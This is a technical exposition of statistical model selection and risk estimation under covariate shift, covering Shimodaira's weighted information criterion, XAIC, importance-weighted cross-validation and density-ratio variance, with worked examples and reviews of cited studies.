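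The misfit is hard to detect from the source data, because it is only 0.02 and the training error has a standard deviation of 0.14. Adding an x² term makes the model correct and, with 100 observations, lowers −2 log L by about 3 on average. That exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 but not XAIC's of 18. By the large-sample formulas, the quadratic model predicts the target better than the line from about 50 observations onwards, but the average drop doesn't reach XAIC's threshold until n is about 850. XAIC's penalty includes the quadratic model's estimation error in the target but not the line's misfit there, so in this case the stricter threshold makes model selection worse.

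The nonzero gradient also makes the target risk vary more from fit to fit. For a correct model, the target risk of a particular fit differs from the average risk by order 1/n, which is too small to matter in large samples. The term gᵀ(θ̂ − θ_S) raises this difference to order 1/√n. In the example with 100 observations, the target squared error of individual fits has a standard deviation of about 0.26, nearly twice that of the training error. Even a perfect estimate of the average risk could therefore differ noticeably from the risk of the fitted model in use.

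### Weighting the log-likelihood

Shimodaira's remedy, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, uses the density ratio both to fit the model and to estimate its risk. The weighted fit θ̂_λ minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^λ · (−log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)).

The weighting exponent λ is usually between 0, which gives the ordinary fit, and 1, which applies the full weights. With λ = 1, the expression is an unbiased estimate of the target risk at every fixed θ, so its minimizer approaches the best parameter for the target as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong. Survey statisticians already used this kind of weighting when their sampling scheme favoured some units over others.

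In the example, raising the ratio to the power λ makes the source inputs count as if they came from a normal distribution with mean 2λ. The fit then approaches the best line for inputs centred there:

| Exponent λ | Line the fit approaches | Misfit in the target | Estimation error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 6.7/n |
| 0.5 | 0.2x | 0.07 | 28/n |
| 1 | 0.4x − 0.3 | 0.02 | 574/n |

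Half weighting removes most of the avoidable misfit. With 1,000 observations it gives an excess squared error of about 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary fit. Full weighting wins eventually, because 0.02 is less than 0.07, but a few observations with large weights make it much noisier. (The figure of 574/n holds only in very large samples. It comes mostly from inputs above 4, which the source produces about once in 30,000 draws.)

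Misfit also increases the estimation error. Zhang and colleagues show this for least squares by splitting the large-sample covariance of the weighted fit into a part due to noise and a part due to the distance between the model and the truth. With full weighting, the estimation error is 328/n when the straight line is correct and 574/n when the truth is curved.

Kanamori and Shimodaira give the general argument for full weighting in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. When the model is misspecified, weights that are not proportional to the density ratio generally make the estimate converge to a parameter other than the best one for the target distribution. The extra loss this causes stays constant as the sample grows, while the estimation error shrinks, so full weighting predicts better with enough data, though the argument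 doesn't establish how much is enough.

### Deriving the penalty

To choose λ, or simply to know how well the weighted model will predict, one needs an estimate of its target risk. The natural starting point is the ratio-weighted training loss

R̂_T(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · (−log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)).

The ratio appears here to the first power whatever λ was used in the fit, because the target does not depend on λ. At a fixed θ, R̂_T(θ) is an unbiased estimate of R_T(θ). At θ̂_λ, the estimate is generally too low because the same observations determined the fit, and the penalty must correct this bias.

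Let θ_λ be the parameter value that the weighted fit approaches. Write s for the gradient of the log loss at θ_λ (the score, apart from its sign) and H for the curvature of the weighted loss, which is the source average of r^λ times the second derivatives of the log loss. Since θ_λ minimizes the weighted loss, E_S[r^λ s] = 0. The expansion used for ordinary maximum likelihood now gives

θ̂_λ − θ_λ ≈ −H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^λ sᵢ.

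Next, expand both the target risk and its estimate around θ_λ, and subtract one from the other:

R_T(θ̂_λ) − R̂_T(θ̂_λ) ≈ [R_T(θ_λ) − R̂_T(θ_λ)] + [∇R_T(θ_λ) − ∇R̂_T(θ_λ)]ᵀ (θ̂_λ − θ_λ).

The second-order terms almost cancel, leaving a remainder smaller than 1/n. The first bracket has mean zero because θ_λ is a fixed parameter. In the second bracket, ∇R̂_T(θ_λ) is the average of r(xᵢ)sᵢ, and its expected value is ∇R_T(θ_λ). The bracket therefore contains only sampling noise, even though the gradient is not zero, so the problem that made XAIC fail does not arise here.

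What remains is the correlation between this noise and the error in θ̂_λ. Different observations are independent, so only products of terms from the same observation contribute. Each of the n observations contributes E_S[r sᵀ H⁻¹ r^λ s]/n², and their sum is

optimism = tr(H⁻¹ E_S[r^(1+λ) s sᵀ]) / n.

One factor of r comes from estimating the target risk, and the factor r^λ comes from the fit. In *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, Iba and Yano (2021) derive a Bayesian criterion whose penalty contains the same power of the ratio.

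On AIC's scale, this is Shimodaira's criterion:

IC_w = −2 L₁(θ̂_λ) + 2 tr(J_w H_w⁻¹).

Here L₁ is the log-likelihood with each observation weighted by r(xᵢ), J_w is E_S[r^(1+λ) s sᵀ], and H_w is the H from the derivation. Dividing by 2n turns the first term into R̂_T(θ̂_λ) and the second into the optimism. Shimodaira's theorem, as restated in the chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, is that IC_w/(2n) and the target risk have the same average, up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The theorem holds even if the model is wrong. It assumes that the density ratio is known, but J_w and H_w can be replaced with estimates that converge to them. Without covariate shift, r is 1 everywhere and IC_w reduces to Takeuchi's criterion.

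For a linear model with noise variance 1, one can compute the criterion from the residuals eᵢ of the weighted fit. Substituting sample averages for both matrices gives

IC_w = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) eᵢ² (1 + 2hᵢ),

apart from a term that is the same for every fit. The leverage hᵢ now measures how strongly the weighted fit at xᵢ depends on yᵢ. For small leverages, 1 + 2hᵢ is close to 1/(1 − hᵢ)², the factor by which leave-one-out cross-validation enlarges a squared residual.

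In the quadratic example, the trace for the ordinary fit is 10.5. With 100 observations, the ratio-weighted squared error averages 1.20 and the penalty adds 0.21, which gives the correct value of 1.41. On average, IC_w therefore accounts for the misfit that XAIC leaves out. But the density ratio is so uneven that the standard deviation of the weighted error exceeds 1, so an estimate of the target risk from a single sample of this size would be very unreliable.

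### Why the penalty differs from XAIC's

When the fit is unweighted, J_w is the source average of r s sᵀ. If the model is also correct, s sᵀ has the same average as the curvature at each input, so weighting it by r makes J_w equal to I_T. H_w equals I_S, so the penalty is 2 tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), twice the trace term. XAIC's penalty for the same fit is p plus the trace term, although both criteria estimate the same target risk.

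The difference lies in the training losses to which they add these penalties. The average target risk of the fit is R_T(θ₀) + tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). Since the ratio-weighted training loss falls short of it by tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, that loss must average

R_T(θ₀) − tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n).

On average, the unweighted training loss is R_S(θ₀) − p/(2n). Each penalty has two parts. The first adds the increase in target risk caused by estimation error, which is the trace term in both criteria. The second offsets the drop in training loss from fitting noise, which is p for the unweighted loss and the trace term again for the weighted loss. This second part differs because a model fits the noise more closely at some inputs than at others, and weighting changes how much those inputs count.

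For example, the trace term for the correct straight line in the earlier example is 6, so XAIC's penalty is 2 + 6 = 8 and Shimodaira's is 12. With 100 observations and squared error, the unweighted training error averages 0.98 and the weighted one 0.94. Adding XAIC's 0.08 to the first and Shimodaira's 0.12 to the second gives 1.06 both times. Adding Shimodaira's penalty to the unweighted error would give 1.10, which is too high.

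The weighted loss also starts from R_T(θ₀) rather than R_S(θ₀), so IC_w does not need van Ommen's assumption of equal irreducible loss. XAIC, however, avoids the density ratio and the noise it adds. I_T and I_S are averages over inputs, whereas estimating J_w also requires squared residuals. When the ratio is mild, both criteria are worth calculating for the ordinary fit. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, the model probably fits the target worse than the source, or the irreducible loss differs between them.

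### When weighting improves the fit

In large enough samples, the ordinary fit is best when the model is correct, and full weighting is best when it is wrong. Most practical cases fall between these two, and the best exponent depends on how much misfit weighting can remove compared with how much estimation error it adds.

Kanamori and Shimodaira, in their chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, give an example where weighting helps at a modest sample size. They fit a straight line to 100 observations when the true relation is y = −x + x³ plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The source inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The best line has a slope of 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target, so the unweighted fit gets the direction of the relation wrong in the target. Its misfit there is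 0.20, more than twice the noise variance of 0.09.

For their sample, IC_w was lowest at λ = 0.56. In large samples, a fit with that exponent has a slope of −0.59 and a target misfit of 0.006, compared with 0.004 for full weighting, so partial weighting removes nearly all the avoidable misfit. In this example, 100 observations are enough because the target lies mostly inside the source and the density ratio never exceeds 3.7. However, the best exponent can vary between samples from the same two distributions. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) found this in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* when they fitted a line to a curve with the target at the edge of the source.

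Ge and colleagues extend their finite-sample analysis to misspecified models. They measure the excess risk of the fully weighted fit against θ_T, the best parameter for the target within the model. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

R_T(θ̂₁) − R_T(θ_T) ≤ c · tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) · log(p/δ)/n,

where θ̂₁ is the fit with λ = 1 and n must again exceed a threshold. G_w is E_S[r² s sᵀ], which is J_w for λ = 1, so the trace in the bound is the same as in Shimodaira's penalty. Because the result requires a bounded density ratio, it covers the cubic example but not the quadratic one.

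They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, but only for source and target distributions, a model and a set of possible truths that they constructed. They say they restricted the proof this way because it is difficult to describe how the truth departs from the model. The result shows that full weighting sometimes achieves the best possible rate, but not how often.

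The practical disagreement is about how wrong models usually are. Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming a more realistic assumption because large modern models can approximate almost any relation. This is partly right, since a flexible enough model can fit both the source and the target. But a model can be nearly correct on the source and still be badly wrong on the target, as the flat line is in the quadratic example. A very flexible model may also have too many parameters for an expansion that holds p fixed while n grows. I_S is then often close to singular, and neither penalty is reliable.

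### Other weights and many inputs

Nothing in the derivation requires the weights to be powers of the density ratio. For any weight function w(x) in the fit, the optimism is tr(J_w H_w⁻¹)/n, where J_w is E_S[r w s sᵀ] and H_w is the source average of w times the second derivatives of the log loss. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use this freedom to search a larger family of weights,

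w(x) = [1 − λ + λ r(x)^((1−α)/2)]^(2/(1−α)).

Every member of the family gives the ordinary fit at λ = 0 and the fully weighted fit at λ = 1, and α determines the path between them. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the familiar r^λ. At α = 3 it gives r/(λ + (1 − λ)r), which never exceeds 1/(1 − λ) and so limits the influence of any one observation. The method's name comes from information geometry, which treats distributions as points in a curved space and these paths as curves between the source and the target.

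Kimura and Hino fitted a line to a quadratic relation with 1,000 source observations and repeated the experiment ten times. The mean squared error on the target was 160.2 for the ordinary fit, 33.8 for full weighting, 31.1 for the best-known family r^λ and 28.4 when Shimodaira's criterion chose both λ and α. Full weighting alone gave nearly all of the improvement. The gain from the second parameter is about the size of the reported standard deviations, which are between 2 and 3. The errors are also hard to reconcile with the stated set-up, under which the ordinary fit should have a target error of about 476 if the distributions are specified by their variances, or about 50 if by their standard deviations. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the differences are not reliable.

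A different extension deals with regressions that have more candidate inputs than observations. Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, analyze a method that adds inputs to a weighted regression one at a time and uses a criterion to decide when to stop. The weights are density ratios cut off at a ceiling that rises with n. The criterion multiplies the weighted mean squared residual by

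1 + a(k + 1)d²,

where k is the number of inputs selected so far and a is a constant. If the density ratio has moderate tails, d² is log(p)/n, with p now counting all the candidate inputs. For heavier tails, d² shrinks more slowly. The factor log(p) allows for the search, because with thousands of candidates some will appear useful by chance.

Stopping at the minimum of this criterion provably achieves the best convergence rate the analysis allows, even if the linear model is wrong and the number of relevant inputs is unknown. The theorem requires *a* to be "sufficiently large" without giving a value, so the criterion can select a model, but its minimum is not an estimate of target risk. If the full linear model is correct and the means and covariances of the inputs differ only moderately between source and target, an unweighted version of the method achieves a fast rate without using the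 density ratio.

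## How can leave-one-out cross-validation be corrected?

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) only needs an adjustment for the difference between source and target risk. It tests the model on points left out of the fit, so it does not need the correction for overfitting that XAIC and Shimodaira's criterion apply to the training loss. One can either calculate the difference in risk from a formula and add it to LOO, which requires a correct model, or weight the held-out losses by the density ratio, which works without that assumption.

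### Adding the difference

For a correct model, the expansion of the target risk also covers the source, where I_T equals I_S and the trace term is p. The expected source risk of the fit is therefore R_S(θ₀) + p/(2n). LOO has the same expected value apart from the one missing observation, which changes it only by order 1/n². Subtracting this from the expected target risk, R_T(θ₀) + tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), gives

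E[R_T(θ̂)] ≈ E[LOO] + [tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) − p]/(2n) + [R_T(θ₀) − R_S(θ₀)].

In the example of a straight line fitted to 100 observations and used on inputs centred on 2, the trace term is 6 and p is 2. The correction is 4/200 = 0.02 in log loss, or 0.04 in squared error. LOO averages 1.021, so the corrected estimate averages 1.061, against a true expected error of 1.062.

In large samples, corrected LOO is equivalent to XAIC. LOO exceeds the training loss by p/n on average, and adding the correction changes this gap to (p + tr(I_T I_S⁻¹))/(2n), which is XAIC's penalty per observation. When the model is correct and n is large, there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

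Small samples require more care. In a correct linear model with noise variance σ², the residual of observation i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is its leverage. Dividing the residual by 1 − hᵢ turns it into the left-out error, whose variance is σ²/(1 − hᵢ). For given training inputs, the exact correction in squared error is therefore

(σ²/n) · [κ − Σᵢ hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)],

where κ is van Ommen's version of the trace term for the actual inputs. Take the earlier model with 20 inputs, 100 observations and doubled standard deviations in the target. LOO averages 1.26 and the true target error is 2.01. The large-sample correction, (80 − 20)/100, gives only 1.86. Replacing 80 with the average κ of 101 but still subtracting 20 gives 2.07, which is too high because LOO already includes more estimation error than p/n. The sum in the exact formula averages 25.6, and subtracting that gives 2.01.

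In classification, the difference in irreducible loss can be far larger than the rest of the correction. Suppose a logistic regression uses only home language to predict whether a pupil passes a test. The true probability of passing is 0.9 for pupils who speak the school's language at home and 0.7 for the others, so the irreducible log losses are 0.325 and 0.611. With the earlier proportions, 80% and 20% in the source and 50% each in the target, the average irreducible loss is 0.382 in the source and 0.468 in the target, a difference of 0.086. The trace term is 0.625 + 2.5 = 3.125, so with 1,000 source pupils, the part of the correction due to estimation error is only (3.125 − 2)/2,000, or about 0.0006. The difference in irreducible loss can be estimated from the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over source and target inputs, but only if those probabilities are right.

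No published paper appears to state this correction for LOO itself. The closest result is a proposition by Xu and Tibshirani for least squares with a correct linear model. They write the target error as the in-sample error plus σ²/n times (the trace term minus p). Their estimator adds this correction to Mallows' Cp, and for other models it uses a parametric bootstrap instead of the formula. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) adds a term to cross-validation for a different problem, where new observations and held-out ones are correlated differently with the training data. It describes its estimate as unsuitable when training and prediction data come from different marginal distributions.

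### Weighting the held-out losses

IWCV takes the density ratio r(x) as known. Its leave-one-out version is

IWCV = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · (−log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ̂₋ᵢ)).

The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased adds one step to the argument for LOO. Given the other observations, θ̂₋ᵢ is fixed, so weighting the loss on the i-th observation by r changes its expected value from R_S(θ̂₋ᵢ) to R_T(θ̂₋ᵢ). Averaging over the other observations then gives the expected target risk of a model trained on n − 1 observations.

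The weighting step requires covariate shift, overlap and independent observations. The proof does not require a correct model, a smooth loss or a particular fitting method, and it uses no Taylor expansion or limit. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that it therefore covers misclassification rates, nonparametric methods and neural networks. It also covers weighted fits with any exponent λ. Cross-validation with k folds works the same way, but it estimates the risk of a model trained on a smaller share of the data.

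The two corrections behave very differently when the model is wrong. The table uses the earlier straight-line model, fitted without weights to 100 observations, when the true relation is either a straight line or the slight curve 0.1x².

| Average squared error | Truth is a line | Truth is a curve |
|---|---|---|
| True target error | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| LOO | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| LOO plus 0.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
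| IWCV | 1.06 | 1.41 |

LOO with the additive correction is not robust to misspecification, because LOO's robustness applies only to the source risk. LOO measures the line's misfit where the source inputs lie, and the added 0.04 does not account for the line's misfit elsewhere.

IWCV is valid more widely than the additive correction, but it is noisier. In the straight-line case its standard deviation is about 1.3, compared with 0.14 for LOO, so with 100 observations the additive correction is much better if one trusts the model. An estimate can also be right on average but too low in most samples, if it is far too high in a few. This may be why, as Kimura and Hino report, Kouw and Loog (2016) found that importance-weighted estimates consistently fell below the true error.

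### The original experiments

Sugiyama and colleagues tested IWCV on two artificial problems and one real problem, using ten folds rather than leave-one-out. For each problem, they fitted a model with weighting exponents from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used cross-validation to choose the exponent.

The regression experiment fitted a straight line to 150 observations of the curve sin(πx)/(πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.25. The source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean estimate from importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) was close to the true target error for every exponent of the importance weights, while ordinary cross-validation was heavily biased. The exponent chosen by IWCV gave a mean test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for the exponent chosen by ordinary cross-validation.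 The best exponent for each sample gave 0.069, of which noise accounts for 0.0625. Ordinary cross-validation does badly because it selects the exponent that gives the most accurate predictions on the source, where the unweighted line fits best.

The classification problem had two inputs and 500 training observations, with misclassification as the loss. The error rate was 9.0% with the best exponent, 10.8% with the exponent chosen by IWCV and 13.2% with the one chosen by ordinary cross-validation. IWCV achieved a little over half of the possible improvement, compared with nearly all of it in the regression problem. One likely reason is that the density ratio never exceeds 29 in the regression problem but has no upper limit in the classification problem.

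Both sets of figures are for known densities. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the densities from the training inputs and a further 100 or 500 unlabelled target inputs, the errors rose only slightly. Density estimation was easy in these cases because there were only one or two input variables, which followed normal distributions or mixtures of them.

The real data came from brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical activity recorded at the scalp into commands. The task was to classify recordings into one of two intended movements. The 14 data sets came from five people. Each data set had 280 training trials and between 30 and 126 test trials, with two to six inputs per trial. Brain signals drift between sessions, so the training and test inputs had different distributions. The researchers estimated the target density from unlabelled trials in the first half of the later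 session and tested on the second half. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to estimate each of the training and target densities.

| Choice of weighting exponent | Mean error over 14 data sets | Lower error than no weighting | Higher error than no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 19.6% | – | – |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 19.1% | 3 | 2 |
| IWCV | 18.9% | 5 | 1 |
| Best exponent in hindsight | 18.2% | 8 | 0 |

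IWCV beat ordinary cross-validation on three data sets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or about one trial in a test set of 112, and tied on the other eleven. Most of the improvement over the unweighted classifier came from one person's three data sets, where ordinary cross-validation chose exponents that worked equally well. On the data set with the largest measured shift, IWCV chose no weighting, although an exponent of 0.2 would have done better. These results are mildly encouraging for IWCV as a way to choose an exponent. They give little evidence of how accurately it estimates target risk, because the study reports the chosen classifiers' error rates but not how close the estimates came to them.

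### Avoiding n refits

For weighted least squares, IWCV needs only one fit. Suppose we replace yᵢ with the value that the fit without observation i predicts at xᵢ. That fit has no error on the altered observation, so it remains the best fit when we put the observation back. Now restore the real yᵢ. The fitted value at xᵢ depends linearly on yᵢ with slope hᵢ, so it moves by hᵢ times the left-out error. The residual eᵢ is what remains, 1 − hᵢ times the left-out error. Hence, for squared error,

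IWCV = (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · [eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)]²,

with hᵢ = r(xᵢ)^λ xᵢᵀ (Σⱼ r(xⱼ)^λ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ xᵢ.

With λ = 0 the leverages are the ordinary ones.

Other smooth losses require an approximation. The weighted fit makes the sum of the weighted gradients, r(xⱼ)^λ sⱼ, equal to zero. Removing observation i leaves a sum of −r(xᵢ)^λ sᵢ at the old estimate, and a first-order expansion shows how far the parameters must move to bring it back to zero:

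θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂_λ + H⁻¹ r(xᵢ)^λ sᵢ/n,

where H is the average weighted curvature at θ̂_λ. Statisticians call this the infinitesimal jackknife, and the step itself is the observation's influence function divided by n. One has to factorize H once, and each left-out fit then costs a single matrix-vector multiplication.

Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, bound the distance between this approximation and the exact refit. They assume that the gradients are continuously differentiable and that the curvature matrix has a bounded inverse throughout the parameter region and changes smoothly near the estimate. The gradients and second derivatives must have bounded mean squares, but individual ones may be arbitrarily large. Under these conditions the error is at most a constant times (G/n)², where G is the largest gradient entry that any observation can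 have in the parameter region. Removing an observation moves the estimate by up to order G/n, so the error is at most of the order of the largest movement squared.

Their starting fit gives every observation a weight of one, but the result extends to a density-weighted fit if one includes the factor r(xᵢ)^λ in the gradient. G then grows with the largest weight. In the line example, the largest input in a typical sample of 100 is about 2.5, where the density ratio is 20. The approximation can therefore be poor for the observations that IWCV weights most heavily.

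Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, improve the approximation with little extra computation by extending the expansion to higher orders, using automatic differentiation and the same factorized matrix. For least squares, the first-order method multiplies each residual by 1 + h, where h is the observation's leverage, the second-order method by 1 + h + h², and so on towards the exact factor, 1/(1 − h). With a leverage of 0.5, these factors are 1.5, 1.75 and 2. A single Newton step that also removes the observation from the curvature matrix gives the exact factor.

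*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) combines density-ratio weights with leave-one-out residuals to construct prediction intervals rather than to estimate average risk. With exact refits and a known density ratio, intervals with target coverage 1 − α contain the true output with probability at least 1 − 2α under covariate shift. If influence functions replace the exact refits, this guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample size or the order of the expansion grows.

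### Weighted LOO and Shimodaira's penalty

The same expansion shows how IWCV relates to the weighted information criterion. The loss on observation i changes by about sᵢᵀ(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂_λ) when the fit no longer includes it. Inserting the influence-function step, multiplying by r(xᵢ) and averaging gives

IWCV ≈ R̂_T(θ̂_λ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)^(1+λ) sᵢᵀ H⁻¹ sᵢ.

The first term is the ratio-weighted training loss. The sum divided by n approaches tr(J_w H_w⁻¹) as the sample grows, so the second term is the optimism in Shimodaira's criterion. Multiplying everything by 2n gives IC_w.

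Without covariate shift, this is the equivalence of LOO and Takeuchi's criterion, which Stone argued for in 1977. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (Qiu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) restates the result that the leave-one-out log-likelihood is approximately the maximized log-likelihood minus the trace in Takeuchi's penalty. Dæhlen, Hjort and Haff (2026) write in *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters* that Stone's argument was informal and that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved the equivalence formally. Their theorem is also more general, because it allows the function that determines the fit to differ from the loss that evaluates it.

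The weighted case requires that generality because the fit uses r^λ and the evaluation uses r. Dæhlen and colleagues don't discuss covariate shift, but a known density ratio is a fixed function of x, so the weighted loss is still a smooth loss. But the conditions become harder to satisfy. One of their lemmas on cross-validation requires a function that bounds the gradients to have a finite fourth moment, and with full weighting the gradients contain the density ratio. In the line example, the source average of r⁴ is e²⁴, or about 26 billion. This is finite, so it doesn't rule out the equivalence, but it suggests that the equivalence may not be visible at any realistic sample size.

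*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives a similar result for decisions chosen to minimize an average cost. The gap between the training objective and LOO is again an influence-function term of order 1/n, and correcting the training objective for this gap gives an estimate that differs from LOO by less than order 1/n.

If a data set contains many correlated records per patient, leaving out one record keeps near-copies of it in the training data, so LOO and IWCV both underestimate the risk. Qiu and colleagues instead leave out whole clusters, such as all of a patient's records, and approximate the result by summing the gradients within each cluster before forming the matrix K_S. For IWCV, the expansion above suggests building J_w from the cluster sums of r^λ s and r s.

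### Where they differ in finite samples

For squared error, the factors by which the two methods enlarge each squared residual move apart as the leverage grows:

| Leverage | Shimodaira's criterion, 1 + 2h | First-order approximation to LOO, (1 + h)² | Exact LOO, 1/(1 − h)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 3.61 | 100 |

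High leverages can occur even without covariate shift. In the model with 20 inputs and 100 observations, the average leverage is 0.2, and the true squared error on new source inputs is 1.25. LOO estimates this error as 1.26 on average, but the first column's factor gives only 1.11 because it applies a first-order correction to residuals that are already too small.

Weighting the fit raises the leverage of observations with large density ratios. In the line example, the large-sample formula gives an input of 2.5 a leverage of 0.07 in the ordinary fit and 0.25 in the fully weighted one. Suppose, more extremely, that an observation has a density ratio of 20, a leverage of 0.9 and a left-out error of 1. The fit follows it so closely that its residual is only 0.1. It contributes 20 × 1 = 20 to the sum in IWCV but only 20 × 0.01 × 2.8 = 0.56 to Shimodaira's criterion. The criterion therefore favours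 a fit that depends on one observation, whereas exact IWCV counts the full error in predicting that observation from the others. The exact leverage formula is safer when a fit is heavily weighted, and for least squares it requires no extra computation.

When the loss is not smooth, the expansion can miss the effect of leaving out a training case. The derivative of the misclassification loss is zero wherever it exists, so the expansion gives a penalty of zero. Yet removing a case can move the decision boundary past it and turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. IWCV with actual refits counts such changes. Refitting is also needed for procedures that select variables, because the selection may change when an observation is left out.

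*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that LOO requires independent inputs, whereas information criteria require only that the outputs are independent given the inputs, although they need a large sample. If an experimenter placed the training inputs on a grid, the inputs have no source density, so the density ratio in IWCV has no clear meaning. XAIC and the exact additive correction for linear models still work, because both depend only on the positions of the inputs.

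*Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation* (Pronzato and Rendas, 2025) develops another method for chosen inputs. It studies predictors of computationally demanding simulations, whose outputs usually contain no noise. Ordinary LOO tends to strongly overestimate the error when the inputs are well spread out, because removing one leaves an unusually large gap. Pronzato and Rendas treat the unknown function as a draw from a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby inputs have correlated outputs. They use this model to calculate the linear combination of squared LOO residuals that best predicts the squared error at each target input, and then average over the target. The weights depend on where the training and target inputs lie, so they adjust to covariate shift without a density ratio. The method applies to predictors that are linear in the observed outputs. In the paper's examples, it was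 considerably more precise than ordinary LOO and not very sensitive to the choice of Gaussian process, but it was unreliable for estimating how large the worst errors would be.

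## What if the density ratio is extreme, badly estimated or undefined?

Importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV) estimates the target risk without bias if the density ratio r(x) is known. But if r is very large at a few inputs, the estimate can be right on average and still be far off in most samples. In practice one also has to estimate r from unlabelled inputs. At target inputs that the source never produces, r has no finite value, so weighting cannot help.

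### How weights inflate the variance

Treat the fitted model as fixed and write L for its loss on a held-out observation. The weighted average of n such losses has variance

(E_S[r²L²] − R_T²)/n = (E_T[rL²] − R_T²)/n,

because one factor of r turns the source average into a target average. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, compare this with the variance from n labelled target observations, (E_T[L²] − R_T²)/n. The two differ only by the factor r, which is largest at inputs that are common in the target and rare in the source.

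The effective sample size expresses the problem as a number of observations. Suppose that the loss has the same mean and variance at every input, and divide the weights by their sum. The variance of the weighted average is then Σr(xᵢ)²/(Σr(xᵢ))² times that of a single loss, whereas equal weights would give 1/n. The weighted sample is therefore worth

(Σᵢ r(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ r(xᵢ)²

equally weighted observations. Since r averages 1 over the source, this is close to n/E_S[r²] in large samples.

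In the line example, with inputs N(0, 1) in the source and N(2, 1) in the target, r(x) is exp(2x − 2), so

E_S[r²] = E_S[exp(4x − 4)] = exp(8 − 4) = e⁴ ≈ 55.

One hundred observations count as about 2. The trace term, on which XAIC's penalty depends, is only 6 for the same shift.

The gap widens quickly with the number of inputs. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, calculate that E_S[r²] is exp(dδ²) for d independent normal inputs that each shift by δ standard deviations. The trace term of a linear model rises by only dδ². Shifting sixteen inputs by half a standard deviation each therefore reduces the effective sample size as much as shifting one input by two standard deviations, but it raises the trace term only from 17 to 21.

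Leaving inputs out of the ratio never lowers the limiting effective sample size and usually raises it. This is safe if the expected loss doesn't depend on the omitted inputs once the remaining ones are known. Steingrimsson and colleagues call inputs associated with a model's error "prediction error modifiers", and only these need to enter the ratio. If only one of the sixteen inputs modifies the error, using just that input in the ratio lowers E_S[r²] from 55 to 1.3. But we have to know which input that is, and a fitted model's error usually depends at least slightly on every input it uses.

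Maia Polo and Vicente fitted weighted decision trees to ten data sets with 32 or 40 inputs, some of them pure noise. They simulated shifts that left an effective sample size below 1% of the actual size. Trees that used a few selected inputs and an estimated ratio often beat trees that used every input and the true ratio. This suggests that knowing the ratio exactly helps little when the ratio is extreme, but the result concerns fitting rather than risk estimation, and they kept only the simulated shifts where adaptation could help most.

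### Infinite variance and misleading diagnostics

A target that is more spread out than the source causes worse trouble than a shifted mean. If the inputs are N(0, 1) in the source and N(0, v) in the target, then

E_S[r²] = 1/√(v(2 − v)) for v < 2.

This is 1.15 at v = 1.5, 2.3 at v = 1.9 and infinite for v ≥ 2. The general formula for normal distributions in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) implies the same limit, because it is finite only when twice the source variance exceeds the target variance in every direction. The earlier example with 20 inputs and doubled standard deviations has v = 4, so IWCV has infinite variance there, while XAIC is exactly unbiased.

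Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive guarantees for unbounded ratios provided that E_S[r²] is finite. By the law of large numbers, a fixed model's weighted average loss converges to its target risk whenever that risk is finite. If the weighted loss has infinite variance, however, the average converges more slowly than 1/√n and the usual standard errors are meaningless. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that an importance-weighted classifier converges only if E_S[r²] is finite, which is too strong for the risk of a fixed model.

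The data may not reveal any of this. In the line example, half of E_S[r²] comes from inputs above 4, which hardly ever occur in the source. A typical sample of 100 has no input much above 2.5, and the effective sample size calculated from its weights is about 13 instead of 2. For a target variance of 2, the calculated figure is about 85, although the limiting value is zero. A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one is little reassurance unless there is another reason to think the ratio is bounded.

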